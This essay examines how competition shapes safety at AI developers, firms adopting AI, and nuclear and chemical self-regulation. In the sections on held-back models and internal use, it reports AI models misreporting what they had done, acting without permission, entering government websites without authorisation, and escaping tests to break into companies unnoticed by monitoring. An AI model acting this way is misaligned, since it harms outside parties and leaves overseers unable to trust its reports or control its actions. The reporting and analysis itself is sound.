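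Another problem arises when several companies have the same clause. Suppose three developers have protections that block 95% of attempts at misuse, and a fourth releases a model whose protections block 50%. If each of the three may relax its protections as long as they stay stronger than the fourth's, all three could drop to 60%. The careless company would then have set the standard for everyone, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race tended to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and these clauses could make that response company policy.

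The clauses would be easier to defend if someone independent decided when they applied. OpenAI's conditions are stronger as written, since they require a public statement and a check on overall risk before anything changes. Anthropic is more candid in its revision about the limits of acting alone. The revision also creates a better incentive, because it binds the company most tightly when it is in the lead and loses least by delaying. But it binds the company least in a close race, when the sports studies suggest that people take the most risk.

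### Models that developers held back

Developers have also given up sales and speed for safety. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then won the early market.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a much more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. These included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic kept some of its advantage, since these organisations were also valuable customers and the announcement drew attention to its technology. A developer that believes it is ahead is also under less pressure to release quickly. Still, Anthropic could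 have earned more by selling the model widely, and its framework did not require it to be this strict about cyberattacks.

OpenAI went further in September and scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks from start to finish, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by not releasing it.

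Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had delayed the model, whereas Zeff wrote that it had scrapped the release and would work on the safety of later models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

In 2025 OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, partly because it had no test for flattery. In 2026 it had tests for deception and for acting without permission, and it stopped when the later model did badly on them. The change is encouraging because a safeguard should be able to stop a company even when a launch date is close.

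But competitive pressure was unusually weak that month, and other pressures were strong. OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive and other industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown, and executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company in that position might have lost more by releasing a disobedient model than by holding it back. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared such an agent to a car with unreliable brakes. Fazl Barez, another academic quoted there, welcomed the decision but objected that it had depended on a voluntary process inside the company.

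At the end of November Anthropic also announced a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

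Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. No promise in the company's policy clearly required it either, so Anthropic seems to have used the discretion described in version 3.1. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence that a listed company can sometimes slow down without its shareholders objecting, because it covers only one morning's trading and rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

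Mills (2026) had set out the case for that belief in September in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares and needed a stream of better models to justify their valuations. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years, and developers would have to earn a profit on that spending. They also risked losing customers to cheaper models that anyone can download. These incentives are real, but they do not always determine what developers do, since OpenAI cancelled its launch and Anthropic delayed its training while facing them.

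Amodei believes that competition can also work in favour of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few had done so, he wrote, other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. He also wrote that a "race to the bottom" driven by commerce is "very real", and that being the leader gives a company more influence over others but speeds up the whole field. His view has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But companies that copy each other's improvements may also copy the exceptions.

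### Restricting a release does not stop the race

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the three options staff were debating: keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products to a limited group, or ending the training of more powerful models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

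The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows what share of employees agree with them. If their account is right, both companies have shown restraint by holding back models they could have sold, but they have also kept building models that their own staff find difficult to contain, which is hard to explain if safety had always come first.

A developer that withholds a model from the public loses sales but doesn't necessarily fall behind, because its own researchers can use the model to build the next one. Only a pause in training slows its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI's pause in training is therefore better evidence of how willing it is to fall behind than its decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra the following week.

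Some safeguards on AI companies' internal use of their models were missing in 2026. In a briefing reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that this was potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards during the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Claude models broke into three companies during Anthropic's tests, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions.

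Developers may turn protections off for reasons other than haste. They need to know what a model could do if someone stole it or found a way around its restrictions, and Anthropic's 2025 policy said that testing should include models without safety mechanisms for this purpose. This explains why a company would remove a model's refusals, but not why nobody was watching closely enough to notice a break-in. Haste might explain that, but so might the mistaken belief that the test environment was secure. Neither company's account, as Gioino reports it, mentions a rival.

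### Do developers that are behind take less care?

If fear of falling behind weakens safeguards, companies that are behind might be expected to have worse safety records than the leaders. Two assessments from around July 2025 make it possible to check this. The Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index that month, in which independent experts graded companies on their safety practices. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had just compared the leading models on a combined measure of ability.

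| Developer | Score of its best model for ability | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 73 | D |
| OpenAI | 70 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 70 | C− |
| DeepSeek | 68 | F |
| Anthropic | 64 | C+ |
| Meta | Below 60 | D |

There is no visible relationship between developers' safety grades and the capability of their models. The company with the most capable model had a poor grade, and the one with the best grade ranked second from the bottom on capability. The rank correlation is −0.03, where 1 would mean that more capable developers always had better safety grades and −1 that they always had worse ones.

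That number is almost meaningless, however, because adding or removing one company can change it. Without Anthropic, it rises to 0.37, which would suggest that leaders are somewhat safer. The index also gave a failing grade to Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose models were then less capable than most of these. Adding Zhipu near the bottom of the table gives a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.3. With six companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 before statisticians would usually rule out chance. A researcher would need nearly 50 frontier developers to detect a true correlation of 0.4 reliably, and there are not that many.

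Timing makes the table harder to interpret. xAI had released its leading model, Grok 4, only days before the index came out, so it had earned its D mostly while catching up. That fits the theory, but other companies that were catching up had earned better grades. A developer's rank can change in a week, while its safety practices take years to build, so the table may pair a company's current rank with practices formed under quite different pressure.

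Companies' disclosure records are no clearer. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately topped a popular ranking, but it didn't publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published its safety report for Grok 4 the month after releasing the model. Anthropic usually published a detailed report on the day of release. Two of these late or missing reports were for models that were, at least briefly, in the lead. A company that has just overtaken its rivals may be as eager to launch as one trying to catch up.

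Ratings can also fall for companies near the front. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a website's summary of the policy, states that SaferAI, a group that grades safety frameworks, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the 2026 revision. These ratings measure written commitments more than behaviour, so a company that replaces an unrealistic promise with an honest one could lose points without becoming more dangerous. Incident records depend on what companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic look bad because they disclosed break-ins by their models, and a less open company with the same problems would look better.

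Being ahead or behind explains little about how these companies handle safety, because they differ in many other ways, any of which could affect safety as much. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, and it might have been cautious in any position. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, while OpenAI has depended on investors. DeepSeek and Zhipu work under Chinese law, and DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so it cannot withdraw them later.

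Studying one company over time would remove most of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. A researcher could compare how long OpenAI tested each model with how close its managers thought their rivals were at the time. The few available figures show testing time falling from about six months for GPT-4 to days for some models in 2025. This is consistent with growing competition, but automated testing also improved over the period and could also explain shorter tests. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need developers to publish the start and end dates of each round of tests, what the testers did, and what they had no time to do.

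## Organisations adopting AI

Most organisations that use AI buy it from a developer or build on a developer's model. They still decide whether to limit what the system can reach, test it on their own data, have a person check its work, and train staff. Managers may skip these safeguards because a rival has already adopted AI, but also because their own staff want it or because nobody thought of the risk.

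### Why managers buy what they expect to lose money on

In a competitive bandwagon, each firm that adopts a technology increases the pressure on those that have not. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, attributed this pressure to firms' fear of performing below average if many competitors profit from adopting. In their simulations, most organisations in a group could adopt an innovation even when most of them expected to lose by it.

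Suppose an AI system gains a firm 10 if it works and loses it 10 if it fails, and all the firm's rivals have bought it:

| | The firm buys it too | The firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| The system works | Gains 10, level with rivals | Gains nothing, 10 behind rivals |
| The system fails | Loses 10, level with rivals | Loses nothing, 10 ahead of rivals |

If the system has a 40% chance of working, buying it loses 2 on average, so a firm that cares only about profit should wait. Managers may care more about how they compare with rivals, whose results often set the level they aim for. Caring about the comparison would not be enough to make them buy, because a firm that waits is more likely to end up ahead than behind. They would also have to dislike being behind more than they enjoy being ahead. If each point behind counts double, waiting scores 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 10 = −2 and buying scores 0, so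 they buy.

The pressure to buy grows as more rivals buy. If managers compare their firm with the average rival and believe the system has a chance p of working, then with these numbers they buy once the share of rivals that have bought exceeds 2 − 3p. Managers who put the chance at 60% buy once more than 20% of rivals have, while those who put it at 40% wait until more than 80% have.

In an industry of ten firms, two might put the chance at 70%, three at 62%, three at 52% and two at 42%. The first two buy at once. For each remaining firm, 22% of the other nine have now bought, which is enough for the next three to buy. Their purchases are enough for the three after that to follow. The last two then buy too, although they expect to lose money. But if the third group had put the chance at 47% instead of 52%, the bandwagon would have stopped at five firms. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf likewise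 found that small differences between groups of organisations could greatly affect how many joined a bandwagon.

Firms have other reasons to copy each other. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) describes firms that adopt an innovation because they fear looking abnormal to their backers, and firms that adopt it because they assume earlier adopters have useful information. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) similarly distinguishes copying for information from copying to keep level with rivals.

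A manager who copies other firms because they may know more should follow whoever is best informed, in any industry, and stop when adopters report poor results. A manager who fears a rival will watch direct competitors and may continue despite poor results, in case the next version works. In Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's model, bandwagons formed even when firms heard about others' losses. Real firms probably copy for both reasons. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, a study of Japanese soft-drink makers that often copied each other's new products, found support for both explanations.

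### What executives admit to

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understood the value. IBM reported shares of 69% for India and 62% for the UK and Ireland. Only 37% of the whole sample thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

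This is direct evidence that fear affects spending, but it's weaker evidence about AI safety. The statement covered technologies in general, and an executive could agree with it because of a single purchase. It also concerned value, and a firm can waste money on a tool it has tested thoroughly. IBM sells AI and advice on using it, so it benefits if executives think everyone else is hurrying to adopt it. Its vice chairman wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who fail to put AI to use have made "a conscious business decision not to compete".

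Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers, 67% of whom had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. If that means one in seven of those who felt pressure, it is about 10% of the sample rather than 14%, but either figure represents hundreds of people. Because the wording combines competitors with internal demand, the survey can't show how many would have acted on their concerns if there had been no competitor. Trend Micro sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from alarm about them.

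EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at large American technology companies and found that 85% put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting before launch and "total" regulatory alignment. Few sensible managers would choose the second option for every product, so leaders of firms with good, ordinary testing programmes would probably have chosen speed too.

Pressure to adopt AI sometimes comes from the board rather than the chief executive. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) found that 54% of chief executives agreed, and another 7% strongly agreed, that their board was rushing AI. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that the survey cannot show whether the boards or the executives were right about the pace. Boards may see a threat that managers prefer to ignore.

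Some evidence supports the assumption that managers suffer more from being behind than they gain from being ahead. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), half of the 640 chief executives surveyed thought their job stability depended on getting AI right. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), more than half of the other executives surveyed thought the chief executive or board should resign if the company lost market share because of a poor AI strategy.

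But failing alongside everyone else may not be safe either. Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* describes a survey of 900 chief executives by Dataiku, which sells AI software. The survey also found that 56% believed competitors had stronger AI strategies. They may be right, since every firm except the best has at least one stronger competitor. Malaysian Business reports that, in the same research, 65% worried more about over-investing and choosing the wrong software than about moving too slowly. If so, fear of falling behind was common in 2026 but was not most executives' main worry about AI.

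### How many rivals have really adopted AI?

Executives who want to know whether they are behind will find very different answers. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the bureau's figures up to early October 2026, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (The Brussels Times) reports the official European figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares figures from the consultancy McKinsey and the payments company Ramp.

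| Who was counted | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU businesses with at least 10 staff, 2025 | Any AI technology | 20% |
| US businesses, September–October 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US businesses with at least 250 staff, October 2026 release | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
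| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive reports active use | 69% |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents, May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the gap between surveys of AI use comes from how they count firms. Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. A survey that counts every firm equally will therefore find much less AI use than one that gives more weight to large employers. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI, which could inflate the figures executives give.

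In the example above, managers who give the system a 40% chance of working would buy it if they believed McKinsey's figure described their rivals, but not if they believed the figure in any other row of the table. The relevant figure is the share of their direct competitors that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts this share at between 50% and 60% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. It also found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three business functions or fewer, so a rival counted as using AI may have done little more than give its marketing staff a chatbot.

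Executives also seem to have overestimated the gains from AI, which would make them buy it sooner. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that in 2024, 49% of chief executives expected their AI investments to be aimed mainly at growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said they were. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 survey asked about generative AI and the 2026 survey asked about AI agents, which act with some independence.

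Many firms feel no pressure to adopt AI. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, most firms that don't use AI say it does not apply to their operations.

### Which safeguards are missing

Access controls limit the damage an agent can do. CIO Influence reports a survey in which 40% of organisations said their AI agents could write to email, 25% to code repositories, and 8% to identity management systems. An agent that can write to identity management systems could create accounts and give itself or others more access. Netskope (2026) found AI tools at 73% of the organisations it surveyed, but controls that enforced policy in real time at only 7%. Netskope sells such controls, and the organisations without them may still have had weaker protections.

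Hospitals provide the best evidence on local testing. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of the American hospitals they studied used predictive models, but only 61% of those had checked accuracy on their own patients, so about a quarter of all the hospitals were using models without this check. Hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to have checked, so a shortage of money and specialists may explain the missing checks better than rivalry does.

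Human review is also patchy. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 36% of respondents said that people approved most AI actions in advance, 26% said that people reviewed some afterwards, and 20% did not know. Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear limits on which decisions an agent can make without a person's approval.

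Economist Impact's *AI Irony* (2026) found that 88% of 639 executives saw AI as a source of competitive advantage, while 38% had enough budget to train staff to use it. Kyocera, which sells document technology, supported the research.

None of these surveys compares organisations that hurried with those that took their time, so they cannot show that haste caused the gaps. Projects often miss checks without any executive having decided to drop them, and reviewers cannot stop a project they don't know about. EY's respondents said 52% of AI projects begun by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. In a survey of 2,000 technology chiefs, IBM (2026) found that 70% thought teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. Competition could be responsible if it leads executives to demand quick results from every department, but staff could also be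 adopting the tools simply because they like them.

### Counting the harm

The same IBM survey gives a rough count of incidents in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful and a person had to correct it. Organisations reported an average of 54 in the past year. They rated 17% as severe, or about nine each, and 37% of the severe ones exposed data or breached security. These figures are per organisation, not per agent or task, so they don't show how often agents fail.

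IBM, which sells AI systems with built-in controls, also reported that organisations using such systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, while running 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons involve the same groups, the organisations with built-in controls had about 95% fewer incidents per agent. Controls may help a great deal, but an effect that large probably also reflects differences in what the agents do and how firms record mistakes.

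Security breaches raise a similar difficulty. IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches covered 600 breached organisations, of which 13% had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of that 13%, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. The report did not give the same figure for organisations that had not been breached. If nearly all of them also lacked these controls, the 97% would be little evidence that missing controls caused the breaches.

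### Zillow and Klarna

There is evidence of pressure to catch up at Zillow, an American property website. It began buying and reselling homes in 2018, using its own machine-learning model to help set its offers. In the second quarter of 2021 it bought 3,805 homes, while its main rival, Opendoor, bought 8,494. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Zillow had started a push, called Project Ketchup, to buy more homes faster. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes, many for more than it could expect to sell them for. In November it said it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. The business lost $881 million that year.

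The safeguard was the margin for error in each offer. In a lawsuit that Zillow contested, shareholders alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's recommended prices to win more sellers. If they were right, managers overrode a limit to grow, and the model was only partly to blame. Zillow's chief executive instead blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Opendoor, the market leader, still lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the market turned, which gives that explanation some support. The pressure to catch up probably made Zillow's losses larger, but a firm could lose heavily in this business without it.

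Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed part of an AI deployment, apparently for different reasons. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

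Siemiatkowski's explanation was about cost, not rivals, although commentators often present Klarna as a victim of AI hype. Klarna was also among the first large companies to use AI this way, so it can't have been following a crowd. It may have wanted to impress investors before listing its shares, which is a different kind of pressure. Klarna kept the assistant for most routine questions, and the harm was fairly easy to undo because the company could hire more staff.

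### What waiting costs

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in February 2023. It built its own portal to outside AI models, with controls over the bank's data, and began giving staff access in the summer of 2024. There is no public estimate of what the delay cost. If 60,000 employees would each have saved an hour a week for 18 months, and an hour is worth $80, the bank would have forgone about $370 million, less than half of one per cent of the roughly $81 billion it earned in 2023 and the first half of 2024.

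Several other large banks imposed similar restrictions at about the same time, so JPMorgan had less reason to fear falling behind. A bank that waited alone could have lost customers or skilled staff as well as working time. JPMorgan could also afford to build a safer version, while a small firm would have to wait for someone else to sell one.

Yotzov and colleagues' results suggest that most firms lost little by waiting in the early years of generative AI. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three, so a firm that waited another year might give up about half a percentage point. The technology has improved quickly since they answered, and firms may now lose more by waiting, particularly software firms.

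Waiting can harm other people more than it harms the organisation. A 2021 review for the UK's screening advisers found that 34 of 36 AI systems for reading breast scans were less accurate than a single radiologist. The advisers did not recommend using AI, which probably protected patients. In a later Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with a newer system and 5.0 without it. England screens roughly two million women a year. If the same improvement were possible there, each year of delay would leave about 2,800 more cancers undetected at screening.

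That figure probably overstates the harm, because some of those cancers would never have become dangerous. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 in the Swedish trial, a difference that could be due to chance. England also screens women less often than Sweden and uses different procedures. In February 2025 the British government announced a trial with almost 700,000 women to test how well AI works in the country's screening service.

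## Restraints that worked and failed in other industries

A restraint is anything that keeps a safeguard in place under competitive pressure. It can change what a firm stands to gain or lose by skipping a check, what its managers believe about their rivals, or how much time they have. High insurance premiums and strong unions made injuries more expensive or harder to ignore. The FAA's cap on 737 MAX production reduced what Boeing could gain by rushing, and Microsoft's pause gave programmers time to look for flaws.

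None of these does much to reassure managers who think, as Charles Prince did at Citigroup, that holding back alone would only give business to others. Rivals can try to solve that problem by policing each other. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers both tried this after disasters, with very different results.

### How nuclear operators check each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators elsewhere suffered too, as the public lost confidence and power companies cancelled about 100 planned plants. Wallace (2011) recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that industry leaders set up the institute in less than six months. It evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses incidents and helps struggling operators.

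Roughly every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

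The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each nuclear plant a score from 1, the best, to 5. At a closed annual meeting, it shows the scores to the chief executives of all its members, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business that plant endangers. INPO keeps the scores from the public, which probably makes staff more candid with inspectors but also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

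A poor score can be expensive as well as embarrassing. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, an American law under which operators insure each other. After a large accident, every operator may have to contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor it owns. This gives operators an unusual reason to want their competitors to be careful.

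INPO can also turn to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. A member that ignores INPO therefore risks losing its right to operate.

These penalties make skipping a check less profitable, even if no accident follows. In the earlier worked example, a frightened firm believed that skipping would add 40 to its expected prize and 8 percentage points to its chance of an accident. If an accident would cost the firm 400, skipping adds 32 to its expected loss, so the firm skips. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of noticing the missing check, and that the resulting bad score and higher premium cost the firm 20. Skipping now costs 42 on average, which is more than the expected gain of 40, so the firm keeps the check.

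The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably also changes what operators believe about each other. Each operator knows that inspectors hold the others to the same standard, so it has less reason to think that others are saving money by being careless.

### Has INPO made reactors safer?

The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of American operation before the accident and roughly 4,500 since. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, the country could have expected about 11 more.

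But a single accident is weak evidence of how high the earlier risk was. If the risk had never changed, the only accident in 4,900 reactor-years would still have had about an 8% chance of falling in the first 400. Starting the count just after an accident also makes the later record look better.

More frequent measures give stronger evidence of improvement. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and now produce more than 90%, largely because they spend less time shut down. Camacho reports that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work reduced unexpected shutdowns. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Many of INPO's recommendations may therefore pay for themselves, which makes them easier to enforce than a safeguard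 that only costs money.

INPO was not the only cause of this improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms after 1979, operators gained decades of experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members in the United States. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants.

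INPO's inspections have not caught everything either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner.

King and Lenox suggest that self-policing was easier for nuclear operators because regulation limited competition between them. When INPO began, most operators were local monopolies whose prices the government set. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's reactors were sold to companies that competed to sell power. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after these sales and found that safety did not get worse, and improved on some measures. This suggests that oversight by INPO and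 the NRC could still work under more competition, although the new owners also had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

New reactor companies may be a harder test for INPO. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The programme's target was to start reactors by 4 July. An adviser to one company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it was not yet clear how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Some of the others said they might join, and many are years away from running a plant. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits.

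The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture. But that culture developed under a regulator that could shut a plant down. If the NRC relies on INPO instead of its own checks, it may weaken the threat of a shutdown, which helps INPO get operators to do what it asks.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to adopt.

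Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress every year. The code on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

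*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists among the main dangers of a self-regulation programme that careless firms will join to improve their image and that members will promise more than they do. Outsiders who know only that a company is a member cannot tell whether it is careful. The programme may then protect careless members from criticism that would have made them improve.

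King and Lenox tested whether this happened, using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. But many of them had probably belonged to the association for years, so they may not have joined to hide behind the programme. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later.

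Responsible Care's members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. That stricter test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after the programme began. Their models also explained very little of the variation in how fast companies improved. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not noticeably speed up its members' progress on pollution, and may not have slowed it either.

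The whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

Reducing pollution was also only one of the programme's aims. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants outside the programme, although their research on pollution was as discouraging as King and Lenox's. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company responsible immediately and in public, while extra emissions rarely attract attention.

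### Why one worked better than the other

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who belonged | Every nuclear operator in the country | Roughly a tenth of chemical firms, including many large ones |
| Who checked | A team that included staff from other companies | Each company checked itself |
| What a poor result could cost | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, action by the regulator | Gentle pressure and offers of help |
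| Who paid for an accident | The operator, then all the others through shared insurance | Mainly the company responsible, although the whole industry's reputation suffered |

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, barely changed what a company gained by neglecting a safeguard, and it didn't give companies more time. It could have assured each company that its competitors were making the same effort, but companies had little reason to trust what their competitors reported about themselves.

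The two programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. King and Lenox hypothesise that self-policing needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that successful programmes often use third parties to check on members.

The chemical industry eventually moved in this direction. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described auditing and compulsory compliance as features of Responsible Care. These changes address the most obvious weakness, but King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether they have worked.

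Oil companies considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, but they faced obstacles that nuclear operators had largely avoided. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that 26 companies owned all the American reactors, on 66 sites, while the oil industry had many more companies and projects and more varied technology. Executives also worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that joint action by oil companies raises concerns under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.

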